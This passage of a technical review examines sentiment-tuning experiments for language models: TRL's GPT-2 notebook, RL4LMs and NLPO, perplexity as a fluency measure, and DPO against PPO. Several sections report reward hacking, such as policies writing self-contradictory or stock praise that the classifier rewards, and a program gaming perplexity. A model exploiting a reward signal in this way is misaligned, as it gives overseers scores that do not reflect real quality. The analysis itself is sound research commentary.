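Over 79 updates, the controller can raise β by a factor of at most 1.00512⁷⁹ ≈ 1.50, which would take it from 0.2 to 0.30. Reaching 0.30 would require the divergence to be well above the target from the first update, but the policy starts as an exact copy of the reference model, so the divergence starts at zero and the controller begins by lowering β. If the divergence takes 20 updates to pass 6 nats, β will have fallen to about 0.18 by then, and the remaining 59 updates can raise it only to about 0.24.

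An increase of this size may hardly matter. In the invented example with a repeated word of praise, raising β from 0.2 to 0.3 moves the best policy only from 6.9 nats to 6.7, because it still strongly favors the repeated word.

The notebook's horizon of 10,000 is close to OpenAI's setting. With OpenAI's batches of 1,024, it gives n / horizon = 0.102, and the constant in the 2019 paper is 0.1. The two controllers therefore react at about the same speed per response, and in both, β needs about 35,000 responses to double. OpenAI trained on 2 million responses, which gave β plenty of time to double, but the notebook stops at about 20,000. For β to adapt as much in the shorter run, the horizon would have had to be shorter too. At a horizon of 1,000, β could change by 5% per update and grow about fiftyfold over the run.

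The 6-nat target is also loose for such short texts. Responses average 9.5 tokens, so the target allows about 0.63 nats per token, compared with 0.25 in OpenAI's released code, where the same target is spread over 24 tokens. In the earlier example, a policy that only stopped writing complaints drifted 0.69 nats over the whole text. Any further drift comes from other changes, such as favouring the phrases that the classifier scores highest.

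### Choosing the sentiment with a control token

TRL's companion notebook trains one model to write negative, neutral or positive reviews on request. The program puts "[negative]", "[neutral]" or "[positive]" in front of each opening. GPT-2 has not been trained to treat these ordinary strings as instructions, so it has to learn their effect from the reward.

The reward starts from the same positive logit, written here as s, and depends on the string:

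- For "[positive]" it is s.
- For "[negative]" it is −s.
- For "[neutral]" it is 4 − 2|s|, which is highest when the logit is zero.

The constants give all three requests the same range of rewards, from −4 to 4, when s is between −4 and 4. If the maximum reward for "[neutral]" were lower, the policy would gain less from following that request than from following the others.

Hugging Face trained the published model for 200 updates of 256 responses each, or 51,200 responses in total. It also shows the model's continuations of three openings, and the table gives the rewards.

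| Opening | [negative] | [neutral] | [positive] |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I watched this movie when" | 3.13 | −1.35 | 4.23 |
| "I can remember seeing this" | 3.43 | 0.21 | 4.17 |
| "This 1970 hit film has" | 4.24 | 0.85 | 4.21 |

The requests for positive and negative text clearly work in these examples. After the first opening, the model writes "it was released and was awful" when asked for negative text and "I was younger it was wonderful" when asked for positive text. The neutral continuations do much worse. Their reward is 4 − 2|s|, where s is the positive logit, so their scores imply logits of about 2.7, 1.9 and 1.6 in size. A neutral text should have a logit near zero. If the negative logit has roughly the same size as the positive one and the opposite sign, even the smallest of these means that the classifier gives one sentiment a probability of about 96%.

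Judging by the neutral texts, the classifier seems partly at fault. The continuation "it was released and it was the first movie I" expresses no opinion, yet it gets the lowest reward of the nine, probably because the dataset has no reviews rated five or six. Of the three neutral samples, the one with the highest reward contains the string "Rocket power.783287". This may be chance with so few samples, but meaningless text is one plausible way to keep such a classifier undecided.

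The longer run also lets the KL controller change β more. If the controller uses the same settings as in the first notebook, β can grow by a factor of up to 2.8 over 200 updates, compared with 1.5 over 79.

### From main example to old version

For several years the notebook was the standard introduction to TRL. By version 0.7.0, Hugging Face's *Sentiment Examples* listed both sentiment notebooks, with links to run them in a browser, and a script for several graphics cards. By then the trainer could also rescale and clip the classifier's scores, and it supported adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained while the main model stays unchanged. Switching the adapters off restores the original GPT-2, so the program doesn't need a second copy as the reference model.

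In 2024, the maintainers deprecated PPOTrainer in version 0.11.0, named PPOv2Trainer as its replacement, and planned to remove the old class in version 0.12.0. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* documentation for version 0.11.4 still recommended the sentiment notebook as the full example of PPO. The new class later took over the name PPOTrainer, which makes the change easy to miss.

In the old class, the user writes the training loop, scores each response by any method, and passes the results to a command called "step". In the new one, according to the July 2026 edition of Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the user supplies a reward model at the start and calls "train", and the library runs the loop. The new class has no "step" command, so the notebook's code fails. The movie-review classifier is also hard to use with the new class, which takes a single tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens,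 whereas GPT-2 and DistilBERT use different ones.

The same rewrite removed the adaptive controller. In *Lecture 10* of a course on training language models, Lambert traces the controller to version 0.11.4 of the library. The new trainer uses a fixed β, 0.05 by default. Lambert describes this as part of a wider change in which developers now mostly use a small constant β, or no penalty against a reference model when the reward comes from a program that checks answers.

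Hugging Face's documentation still listed both GPT-2 notebooks in *Sentiment Tuning Examples* in September 2025. By June 2026, the list in *Examples* did not include them. None of the ten general notebooks on that list uses PPO. Five cover supervised fine-tuning, and the other five use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that compares several responses to the same prompt and so needs no value function.

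In March 2026 the maintainers announced TRL v1. The library's index page, Hugging Face's *TRL*, now labels PPO "experimental" but not GRPO. The examples still include a script for positive or descriptive text, which Hugging Face had named "ppo_sentiment.py" by September 2026. Despite its name, the script is closer to OpenAI's 2019 tasks than to the movie review task. Its sample command selects the descriptiveness data and a one-billion-parameter Pythia model. The command is only meant to check that the trainer runs, so it loads an untrained reward model.

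TRL no longer lists the notebook among its examples, and the notebook does not run on the current version of TRL, though it still runs on an old one. In 2026 Syed Sarim Ahsan, a computer engineering student, trained a GPT-2 on the task with TRL 0.11.4 and published the result on Hugging Face as *PPO-GPT2-IMDB*. He also lists the versions of the other libraries, including Transformers 4.46.3 and Accelerate 0.34.2. Anyone who wants to repeat the task needs such a list, because newer versions of these libraries may not work with the old trainer.

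Ahsan used the same two starting checkpoints, learning rate and KL target as the notebook, but halved the batch size to 128 and changed the reward from the logit to the probability of "positive". The average reward rose from 0.37 to 0.98, and the lowest from 0.004 to 0.90. These rewards are probabilities, so they can't be compared with the notebook's 1.69, which is a logit.

The change of reward also affects how much the policy gains from raising the score of an already positive review. Take two reviews, one with logits of +2.6 and −2.6 and the other with +3.6 and −3.6. Their probabilities of being positive are about 99.5% and 99.9%. At β = 0.2, the formula for the best policy favours the second review by an extra factor of e⁵, or about 148, when the reward is the logit, but only about 1.02 when it is the probability. With the probability as the reward, the policy therefore gains almost nothing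 from higher-scoring wording once a review is clearly positive.

A rough calculation suggests that this reward requires little drift from the original model. Suppose 37% of the original model's continuations have a probability of 1 and the rest 0, which matches Ahsan's starting average. At β = 0.2, the best policy writes positive continuations 98.9% of the time, at a divergence of 0.9 nats. Ahsan's measured average of 0.98 is close to this. He doesn't report the divergence, however, so his policy may have drifted further than necessary.

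Even with a capped reward, Ahsan's model can write inconsistent reviews. It may continue the opening "I would not recommend this movie because" with "it is entertaining, suspenseful and a fun ride!" The classifier scores this sentence highly, although its second half contradicts its first. Ahsan presents this as a classic case of reward hacking.

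## Sentiment against fluency in the RL4LMs benchmark

The classifier gives the self-contradictory review from Ahsan's model a high score, so a reward curve alone would not reveal the problem. In *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, Ramamurthy, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2022) therefore added measures of fluency and variety, and had people rate the texts. They made the movie-review task one of seven in GRUE, a benchmark of reinforcement learning for language that also includes summarisation and translation. They also built RL4LMs, an open-source library, to run the benchmark.

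### The set-up

Each prompt is up to 64 tokens of a review, far longer than in the Hugging Face notebook, and GPT-2 adds 48 more. A prompt of that length often contains the reviewer's opinion, so the policy may have to write a positive continuation of a negative review. The data are 25,000 reviews for training and 5,000 each for validation and testing. The reward comes from a DistilBERT classifier trained on the sentiment labels.

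All models use top-k sampling with K = 50, so at each step the program draws from the 50 most probable tokens. Ramamurthy and colleagues found that training and testing need the same sampling rule, because otherwise high rewards in training may not carry over to the test.

PPO uses the original GPT-2, rather than a version fine-tuned on reviews, as both its starting point and its reference model. The supervised baseline is trained for ten passes over only the positive reviews, so it learns to write praise by imitating them. In further runs, reinforcement learning starts from that baseline.

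Training lasts 64,000 steps, but the library counts each token as a step, so the model generates about 1,300 continuations, far fewer than in the notebook or OpenAI's mock task. With so little training and a learning rate a fourteenth of the notebook's, large gains would be surprising.

### Measuring fluency and variety

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. For t tokens, Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* defines it as

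PPL = exp( −(1/t) · Σ log p( xᵢ | earlier tokens ) )

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/32, the perplexity is 32. Ramamurthy and colleagues take a low value as a sign of fluency. Their diversity measures are simple counts:

- Mean segmented type–token ratio (MSTTR) is the share of different words in a short stretch of text, averaged over many stretches.
- Distinct-1 and Distinct-2 are the numbers of different words and of different word pairs, each divided by the total.
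- H₁ and H₂ are the entropies of words and word pairs, which are high when many of them occur about equally often.
- Unique-1 and Unique-2 count the words and word pairs that occur exactly once in all the generated text.

For the human ratings, three crowdworkers judged each of 100 texts per model for coherence and for positive sentiment.

### How NLPO limits the choice of tokens

The paper also introduced a variant of PPO called natural language policy optimization (NLPO). Ramamurthy and colleagues suspected that reinforcement learning on text is unstable because the policy chooses among some 50,000 tokens at every step. NLPO therefore blocks the unlikely ones during training:

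1. The program keeps a second copy of the policy, the masking policy, and refreshes it only every μ iterations.
2. At each step, the masking policy ranks the possible next tokens. The program keeps the smallest set whose combined probability exceeds p, normally 0.9.
3. Every other token gets a probability of zero, and the policy samples from the rest.

Suppose p = 0.9 and the masking policy gives "great" a probability of 0.50, "good" 0.30, "fun" 0.12 and all other tokens together 0.08. The first three add up to 0.92, so the policy being trained can choose only among them. At p = 1 the mask blocks nothing, and NLPO is the same as PPO.

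The KL penalty always compares the policy with the original GPT-2, while the mask is based on a recent version of the policy itself. Once the policy has come to favour a stock phrase, the mask will allow that phrase after its next update.

### Results with the KL penalty

The table shows averages over five random seeds on the validation reviews. The reinforcement learning runs have a KL target of 0.1.

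| Model | Sentiment | Perplexity | MSTTR | Distinct-2 | Unique-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained GPT-2 | 0.489 | 32.2 | 0.682 | 0.294 | 47,620 |
| Supervised | 0.539 | 35.5 | 0.682 | 0.312 | 51,151 |
| PPO | 0.602 | 33.8 | 0.664 | 0.278 | 45,158 |
| NLPO | 0.611 | 33.8 | 0.670 | 0.286 | 46,294 |
| Supervised, then PPO | 0.626 | 35.0 | 0.668 | 0.307 | 50,522 |
| Supervised, then NLPO | 0.620 | 34.8 | 0.672 | 0.310 | 50,734 |

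PPO and NLPO raise sentiment by more than twice as much as supervised training does, with a smaller rise in perplexity and a slight loss of variety. The human ratings agree only in part:

| Text | Coherence | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer's own ending | 4.13 | 3.01 |
| Untrained GPT-2 | 3.60 | 3.10 |
| Supervised | 3.51 | 3.43 |
| PPO | 3.46 | 3.58 |
| NLPO | 3.49 | 3.61 |
| PPO without KL penalty | 3.16 | 4.36 |
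| NLPO without KL penalty | 3.16 | 4.41 |

Raters found the PPO and NLPO texts clearly more positive than the untrained model's, and not detectably less coherent. Their ratings of sentiment and coherence did not reliably separate either method from the supervised baseline. The human ratings therefore give no firm support to the classifier's higher scores for reinforcement learning than for imitation. Raters also agreed poorly with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was between 0.12 and 0.31.

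The same caution applies to an experiment on how to spend a labelling budget. PPO reached a sentiment score of 0.598 with a reward classifier trained on only 2,000 labelled reviews, while a model fine-tuned on 10,000 positive reviews reached 0.539. Ramamurthy and colleagues conclude that improving the reward can be a better use of data than collecting more examples to imitate. But the scores come from a similar sentiment classifier, trained on the full set of labels, so PPO, unlike the supervised model, was trained to maximise something close to the evaluation metric.

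### Is NLPO better than PPO?

The evidence that NLPO beats PPO on this task is weak. Its lead of 0.009 in sentiment is smaller than the standard deviation between seeds (0.023 for NLPO and 0.012 for PPO), and raters saw no difference between the two.

Other tables in the same paper report sentiment scores of 0.637 for NLPO and 0.605 for PPO, with perplexities of 32.7 and 33.5. The sentiment gap is more than twice its standard error. However, the 0.637 comes from refreshing the mask every 20 iterations, the best of four intervals tried (the others gave 0.594 to 0.622). Picking the best of several noisy results tends to overstate performance. The paper's settings list an interval of 5, which may explain the lower figure of 0.611.

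Ramamurthy and colleagues report that, among the models that started from the supervised baseline, raters found NLPO's texts more positive than PPO's by 0.09 points (p = 0.035). This p-value is hard to accept because the same table gives p = 0.591 for a larger difference of 0.15 points between PPO and the supervised baseline. In a single test with 300 ratings per model, a larger difference can't have a higher p-value.

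*Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, a Stanford student project by Qian, Xu and Dupenloup, reports a less favourable result for masking. With 5-token prompts and 40-token continuations, an NLPO-style mask raised sentiment from 0.919 to 0.982, but perplexity also rose, from 46.8 to 64.4. The project wasn't peer reviewed and its set-up differs from the benchmark's, so it doesn't refute the original claim, but it suggests that the mask doesn't reliably protect fluency.

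### Relaxing the limit on drift

The most informative experiment varies the KL target. Ramamurthy and colleagues used a controller like OpenAI's, with β starting at 0.1, and compared targets of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.1 against training with no KL limit.

| KL target | Sentiment: PPO | Sentiment: NLPO | Perplexity: PPO | Perplexity: NLPO | Distinct-2: PPO | Distinct-2: NLPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
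| 0.02 | 0.546 | 0.564 | 33.1 | 33.5 | 0.297 | 0.294 |
| 0.05 | 0.594 | 0.582 | 33.8 | 33.5 | 0.286 | 0.293 |
| 0.1 | 0.602 | 0.611 | 33.8 | 33.8 | 0.278 | 0.286 |
| No limit | 0.838 | 0.858 | 41.9 | 41.4 | 0.197 | 0.201 |

The formula in the paper compares the two models one token at a time, which partly explains why these targets are so much smaller than OpenAI's. A target of 0.1 nats per token allows about 4.8 nats over 48 tokens. It is still stricter per token than the targets in OpenAI's released code and the notebook.

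Raising PPO's KL target from 0.02 to 0.1 increases the sentiment score by 0.056 and perplexity by less than one point. Removing the limit adds another 0.236 to the sentiment score, but it also raises perplexity by eight points and reduces the number of word pairs that occur only once by 31%. The policy then writes stock praise whatever the prompt, which Ramamurthy and colleagues describe as reward hacking.

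Human raters, like the classifier, score PPO's texts as more positive without the penalty. Their sentiment rating rises from 3.58 to 4.36, but their rating for coherence, which the classifier doesn't measure, falls from 3.46 to 3.16.

Without a penalty, NLPO gets almost the same results as PPO. A mask that changes with the policy evidently can't replace a penalty tied to a fixed reference model.

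The ablation gives limited evidence about the best trade-off. It includes no KL target between 0.1 and no limit, although most of the change happens in that range and the notebook's target falls there. The table also lists each run's target KL divergence rather than the divergence it reached, so the results can't be placed on a reward–KL frontier.

### Where perplexity misleads

Ramamurthy and colleagues list the fluency measure as "Perplexity (GPT-2)" without stating which of two possible texts they score, and scoring one measures something different from scoring the other.

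Perplexity is computed by having the trained policy score real reviews. A policy that has stopped writing negative reviews gives real ones a lower probability, so its perplexity rises even if everything it writes is fluent. Perplexity then measures how far the policy has moved from the average reviewer, and only indirectly how well it writes.

The other is that a frozen GPT-2 scores the policy's texts. Repetitive text can then score as fluent, because the model assigns a high probability to a word that has already appeared several times in a row. In an invented example, a 48-token review repeats "great" throughout, and GPT-2 gives the first "great" a probability of 0.001, the second 0.1 and the other 46 a probability of 0.9 each. The perplexity is about 1.3, far better than the 32 in the untrained model's row.

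Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, show that this weakness is built into the measure. If G is the distribution of generated texts and R is the scoring model, the logarithm of the perplexity, multiplied by the length of the text, is

H(G) + KL( G ‖ R )

Here H(G) is the entropy of the generator, which falls as its texts become less varied. A generator can therefore lower its perplexity by writing better text or just by writing less varied text. A generator that always writes the text to which R assigns the highest probability gets the lowest possible perplexity.

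To demonstrate this, Franca and Tong wrote a program that prints the 400 most common tokens in order and then starts again. It scored 19.6, compared with 20.7 for Plaid, a trained language model with 1.3 billion parameters, and 17.1 for real web text. The program also passed a common safeguard, which measures the entropy of the words within each text, because the 400 tokens are all different and the check can't detect that every text is the same.

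Most of the RL4LMs diversity measures are better in this respect because they pool all the generated texts. The reported word entropy of about 8.7 confirms this, since a single 48-word text can't have an entropy above log₂ 48, or about 5.6 bits. If a policy wrote the same review for every prompt, Distinct-2 would fall almost to zero, even if the wording within that review was varied.

Perplexity needs a diversity measure such as Distinct-2 alongside it, because two policies can have similar perplexity but go wrong in different ways. Ramamurthy and colleagues also trained PPO with the KL penalty but with the discount factor γ at 1, as in the notebook, instead of 0.95. Perplexity rose to 41.0, about the same as without the penalty. But Distinct-2 was 0.295, the same as for untrained GPT-2, while the run without the penalty had 0.197.

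Small differences in perplexity are also weak evidence of quality. The supervised model has a higher perplexity than PPO, 35.5 against 33.8, but raters found the two about equally coherent. Without the KL penalty, however, perplexity rose eight points and raters found the text less coherent.

### The benchmark since 2022

GRUE has stopped evolving, although AllenAI, the research institute that hosts the project, calls it an "ever-evolving benchmark" on the project site. The last dated update on the code's home page, AllenAI's *RL4LMs*, is from November 2022, and a minor change to logging followed. Ecosyste.ms records the last code change on 1 March 2024. PT-Edge, a catalogue of software projects, still gave that date in April 2026 and flagged the project as stale. AllenAI has not archived the code, and in September 2026 the RL4LMs documentation still carried a notice that it was "under active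 development".

Reporting perplexity alongside reward has outlasted the benchmark's design. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) reports both for GPT-2, but for movie reviews it uses the two checkpoints from the Hugging Face notebook. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) follows Rafailov and colleagues in using prompts of 2 to 8 tokens, and it plots reward against KL divergence.

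## The sentiment experiment in the DPO paper

In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO, which trains the policy on preference pairs without reinforcement learning. The movie-review task was the first of three tests in their paper and the only one with a known reward. For the other two, summarising Reddit posts and answering users in a dialogue, they used GPT-4 to judge the results. On movie reviews, they reported that DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO used the classifier's score as its reward. This is odd, because PPO then had more information than DPO.

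### From the best policy to a loss

The formula for the best policy takes a reward and gives the policy that maximises the objective. DPO inverts this formula to find a reward that would make a given policy the best one.

1. Take the logarithm of π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x) and solve for the reward:

   r(x, y) = β log[ π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β log Z(x)

2. Assume that labellers choose between two continuations according to the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired choices. It is the two-option case of the formula that OpenAI used for four continuations. With y_w for the preferred continuation, y_l for the rejected one and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), the probability of the observed choice is

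   σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

3. Insert the reward from step 1. Both continuations have the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears twice with opposite signs and cancels:

   σ( β log[ π*(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ] − β log[ π*(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ] )

4. Put the policy in training, π, in place of π*, and adjust its weights to make the observed choices as probable as possible. This means minimising the average over all pairs of

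   −log σ( β log[ π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ] − β log[ π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ] )

The sum over all possible continuations, which made the original formula impossible to compute, no longer appears. The new formula uses only the probabilities of two existing texts under two models, so the program generates nothing during training and needs no value function or separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues call β log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] the implicit reward. They prove that if the reference model gives every continuation a nonzero probability, any reward function can be written in this form plus an amount that depends only on the prompt.

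### One pair, worked through

Suppose β is 0.1 and, partway through training, log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] is +2 for the preferred continuation and −1 for the rejected one. The policy is then about 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to write the preferred text, and about 0.37 times as likely to write the rejected text. The difference between the log-ratios is 3, and multiplying by β gives 0.3. Since σ(0.3) is about 0.574, the loss is −log 0.574, or about 0.554. At the start of training the policy is a copy of the reference model, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.693.

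A pair's effect on the weights depends on the probability that the policy's implicit reward gives to the wrong choice. That probability is 50% at the start and 43% in the example. It falls to 10% once β times the difference reaches about 2.2, which takes a difference of 22 nats at β = 0.1 but only 0.44 nats at β = 5. With a large β, a small change in the policy is therefore enough to make the probability low, and the pair then has little further effect. This is how β limits drift even though the loss has no separate KL penalty.

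The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Values of −4 and −7 give the same loss of 0.554 as +2 and −1, although in the first case the policy writes the preferred text 55 times less often than the reference model does. That probability must shift to other texts, which do not appear in the loss for this pair. Critics of DPO have emphasized this property.

### Making pairs with a classifier

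Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-2-large as the policy and a RoBERTa-large sentiment classifier as the ground-truth reward because the smaller default models had generated poor text and inaccurate rewards. In the main text they write that they ran supervised fine-tuning on IMDb "until convergence", but in the appendix they report one epoch on a subset of the data. Both descriptions can be true if the model had stopped improving by the end of that epoch. Anyone repeating the experiment has to choose between them, which matters because the fine-tuned model is also the reference model for measuring drift.

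The prompts were the first 2 to 8 tokens of reviews. For each of 25,000 prompts, the fine-tuned model wrote four completions, and the classifier ranked them by their probability of being positive. Four completions form six pairs, so the 100,000 completions gave 150,000 pairs. Each completion appears in three pairs, and some pairs are redundant because ranking A over B and B over C already implies A over C.

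The text the classifier scores higher always wins its pair, whereas the derivation assumes labellers who sometimes choose the lower-scoring text. In the earlier invented example, a complaint has a reward of −2, ordinary praise +1 and a repeated word of praise +4. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a labeller prefers ordinary praise to the complaint 95% of the time, and the repeated word to ordinary praise also 95% of the time. With enough such choices at β = 1, DPO would recover the best policy from the table, which writes ordinary praise 92% of the time. If the higher-scoring text wins every time, the loss instead keeps falling as the probability of writing the repeated word approaches 100%, whatever β is.

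Real training stops long before that point. A continuation with a probability of one in a thousand would also appear among the four completions for only about 100 of the 25,000 prompts, so DPO would rarely train on it. But the proof that DPO and PPO have the same best policy doesn't strictly cover pairs labelled in this way. Here β still limits drift in practice, but it is no longer the exact penalty per nat of divergence, so it is better to compare the methods by the reward and divergence they reach than by their values of β.

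### The runs

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with five other ways of training the same model:

| Method | What it trains on | What varies between runs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | The pairs | β of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 5 |
| PPO | A reward model learned from the pairs | KL target of 3, 6, 9 or 12 nats |
| PPO with the true reward, off the shelf | The classifier's score | KL target, as above |
| PPO with the true reward, tuned | The classifier's score | KL target, as above |
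| Unlikelihood | The pairs, raising the probability of preferred texts and lowering that of rejected ones without DPO's weighting | Strength of the second part: 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 or 1 |
| Preferred-completion fine-tuning | Only the preferred texts, by imitation | Random seed |

The sweep had 22 runs in total. If each version of PPO used all four targets, that leaves two seeds for preferred-completion fine-tuning.

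The learned reward model also started from GPT-2-large. The researchers trained it on the pairs for three epochs and kept the checkpoint that best predicted held-out choices. They cite the trlX library for the off-the-shelf PPO in the main text but refer to "TRL" and its default settings in the appendix. These are separate libraries, so it is not certain which one they ran. Their own version of PPO normalised the rewards, used 1,024 texts per update and was tuned further. By default, DPO used 64 pairs per update and a learning rate that rose from zero to 10⁻⁶ over the first 150 updates.

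Every 100 training steps, the researchers measured each policy's average reward on test prompts and its sequence-level KL divergence from the reference model, which is the sum of the divergences at each token of the continuation. Each pair of measurements is one point on the plot, and a method's frontier runs along its highest points.

In the researchers' words, DPO had the best frontier "by far", and its trade-off "strictly dominates" PPO's. DPO's frontier was also above those of both versions of PPO that used the true reward.

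### What the gap over PPO measures

DPO beat PPO with the true reward despite having less information about that reward. PPO received the classifier's score for every text it wrote, while each of DPO's preference pairs recorded only which of two texts scored higher, not by how much. PPO also optimises the same trade-off between reward and divergence that the frontier shows, so if it had found the best policy for each value of β, no other method could have scored higher at the same divergence. The gap therefore measures how far these PPO runs were from the optimum.

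PPO had a similar shortfall in OpenAI's 2019 experiments until it was trained for much longer. Rafailov and colleagues trained until the runs converged, but a reward curve can flatten well below the optimum. They did not plot an estimate of the optimum as OpenAI had done, so their results don't show how far below it PPO or DPO was.

The timing of the measurements may have favoured DPO. If a step means one update for both methods, DPO had seen 6,400 pairs at its first evaluation, about 4% of the data, and its learning rate was still rising. By then PPO had generated and learned from 102,400 texts, five times as many as in the whole Hugging Face notebook run, which reached a divergence of more than 6 nats. The plot could therefore show DPO in detail at small divergences, while PPO may have moved past them before its first evaluation.

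PPO's KL targets may have made this worse. Suppose the reward is the probability of "positive" and about half of the reference model's continuations are clearly positive. A policy that writes only those continuations scores close to the maximum of 1 at a divergence of 0.69 nats. PPO's lowest target was 3 nats. The usual adaptive controller would keep lowering β until the policy had drifted that far, even with almost no reward left to gain. DPO had no target to reach, and at β = 5 its preference pairs contribute much less gradient after a very small change in the policy. These two explanations are guesses from the published settings. Rerunning PPO with lower targets and earlier checkpoints would test both.

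Rafailov and colleagues attribute PPO's difficulties to the highest value that the objective can reach for a prompt, β log Z(x), which varies from prompt to prompt. PPO has to learn these differences with its value function, and its updates are noisy until that function is accurate. DPO compares two continuations of the same prompt, so β log Z(x) cancels out. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) adds that PPO estimates the effect of an update from single noisy samples, while DPO can calculate its loss exactly from the data. But the paper also notes that no theorem guarantees that a lower DPO loss means a higher expected reward.

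This kind of noise is a real disadvantage of PPO, and the researchers didn't neglect PPO, since they tuned it more than they tuned DPO. The experiment is good evidence that DPO gets a strong result on this task with little effort, but much weaker evidence about what a well-run PPO can do.

### A rerun with a different loss

Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024) also used the movie-review task as a test in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*. They again used GPT-2-large, but trained their own sentiment classifier on IMDb and used its log odds as the true reward, as OpenAI had done. They evaluated each checkpoint on 512 test prompts, with four completions of up to 512 tokens per prompt. Neither axis of their plot is comparable with the one in the DPO paper, because log odds have no upper limit and the model can drift further over a longer text.

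They criticise DPO for the direction of the KL divergence it minimises. Maximising the RLHF objective means minimising KL( π ‖ π* ), as in the proof of the formula for the best policy. They prove that a generalised form of DPO instead minimises KL( π* ‖ π ) in the limit of many completions per prompt. The direction makes no difference if the model can represent π* exactly, but a real network usually can't.

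For example, suppose π* writes short raves 49.5% of the time, long appreciations 49.5% of the time and a muddled mixture of the two 1% of the time, but the network can represent only two policies. One writes short raves 98% of the time and each of the other two kinds 1% of the time. The other writes all three kinds equally often.

| Policy | KL( π ‖ π* ) | KL( π* ‖ π ) |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly raves | 0.63 | 1.59 |
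| All three equally often | 0.91 | 0.36 |

The first policy is better under the RLHF objective because it almost never writes anything π* avoids. The second is much better under the other divergence because it covers everything π* writes, even though a third of its texts are muddled.

Ji and colleagues therefore proposed efficient exact optimisation (EXO), which minimises the divergence in the direction that the objective requires. For several completions of one prompt, it computes one set of probabilities from the policy's log-ratios and another from the rewards, and brings the first close to the second. On movie reviews, EXO's frontier was well above DPO's when both trained on pairs. In a second comparison, where both methods used scores from a learned reward model, DPO's frontier improved with four completions per prompt but got worse with eight, which the researchers take as a sign that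 DPO minimises the wrong divergence. For one randomly chosen prompt, they also estimated how each policy distributed its probability over 256 samples. EXO's distribution was close to the best policy's on the most likely texts, while DPO gave too much probability to unlikely ones.

The direction of the divergence may not explain the whole difference. When EXO trains on pairs, it treats the preferred text as better with probability 1 − ε, slightly below 1. At ε = 0.01, its loss reaches zero when β times the difference between the log-ratios is about 4.6, and a larger difference increases the loss again. Standard DPO's loss keeps falling as the difference grows on pairs that the classifier always labels the same way. Some of EXO's advantage could come from this smoothing, which would also be easy to add to DPO.

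Ji and colleagues trained PPO only on a learned reward, so their rerun does not test the most surprising claim in the DPO paper. It does show that a better frontier than DPO's is possible with this kind of data, since another method reached one using the same pairs.

### PPO with better settings

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) made the most direct challenge to DPO's reputation. They tested dialogue, safety and programming tasks, but not movie reviews, and PPO beat ordinary DPO wherever they compared the two. The table shows two of their results alongside summarisation results from the other two papers. Each row uses a different measure, so results can only be compared within a row.

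| Test | Measure | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues, Reddit summaries | GPT-4 prefers the model's text to a human-written summary | 61% | 57% |
| Ji and colleagues, Reddit summaries | GPT-4 prefers the model's text to the chosen summary in the dataset | 30.5% | 52% |
| Xu and colleagues, dialogue | Score from a reward model not used in training | 0.611 | 0.718 |
| Xu and colleagues, programming contests | Problems solved with ten submissions | 0% | 22.4% |

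The first two rows use Reddit posts from the same collection, but the order of the methods is reversed. The models, comparison summaries and implementations differ between the two rows. Because the order reverses, neither result supports a general ranking.

Xu and colleagues also found that PPO can make a model better or worse depending on its settings. On introductory programming problems, the model solved 38.6% after supervised fine-tuning alone, and PPO with batches of 64 reduced this to 18.0%. Rescaling the advantages in each batch to a common range brought it back to 38.1%, and larger batches raised it to 42.3%. Finally, letting the reference model slowly follow the policy raised it to 44.4%.

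These findings make bad tuning a plausible explanation for the movie-review result, but they don't identify the mistake. Rafailov and colleagues already used batches of 1,024 and normalised their rewards. A moving reference model is also unlikely to help in this task, because the frontier measures drift from a fixed model, and a penalty against a moving one no longer controls that drift.

Xu and colleagues prove that every policy PPO can reach by optimising a reward model learned from the pairs also minimises the DPO loss, but that PPO can't reach some of the policies that minimise the DPO loss. Their example has three possible responses. The reference model writes the first two half the time each and never writes the third. The only pair in the data prefers the first to the second. The DPO loss is zero for any policy that never writes the second response and sometimes writes the first, including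 one that writes the third 90% of the time. PPO can't reach that policy, because the penalty for writing something the reference model never writes is infinite.

The example doesn't strictly apply to GPT-2, which gives every token a probability above zero, and the theorem in the DPO paper excludes such cases. But the problem remains when the third response is very rare. Because the pair contains no information about that response, the loss doesn't stop the policy from writing it. A reward model trained on the same pair could also overrate the response, but a policy trained with PPO would have to generate it during training and would then incur the KL penalty for it. In a small simulation by Xu and colleagues with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised the probability of one response from 0.11 to 0.23 even though it was missing from the pairs.

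How much this matters depends on where the pairs come from. In their safety experiment, the pairs came from a different source than the model's earlier training data, and the model trained with DPO gave safe answers only 55.4% of the time. Fine-tuning the model on safe responses from the same source as the pairs before running DPO raised this to 71.8%. Further rounds of DPO on pairs made from the model's own answers raised it above 99%, about the same as PPO, though the answers were still less helpful than PPO's.

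The movie-review experiment avoided the mismatch because the reference model wrote every text in the pairs. Its labels also had no errors, because the classifier that ranked the texts was the true reward. Few practical applications of DPO have either advantage. According to Lambert in *Lecture 6* of his course, people did not find data and settings that made DPO work well until about the autumn of 2023, several months after the paper appeared.

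### Fixed pairs against fresh samples

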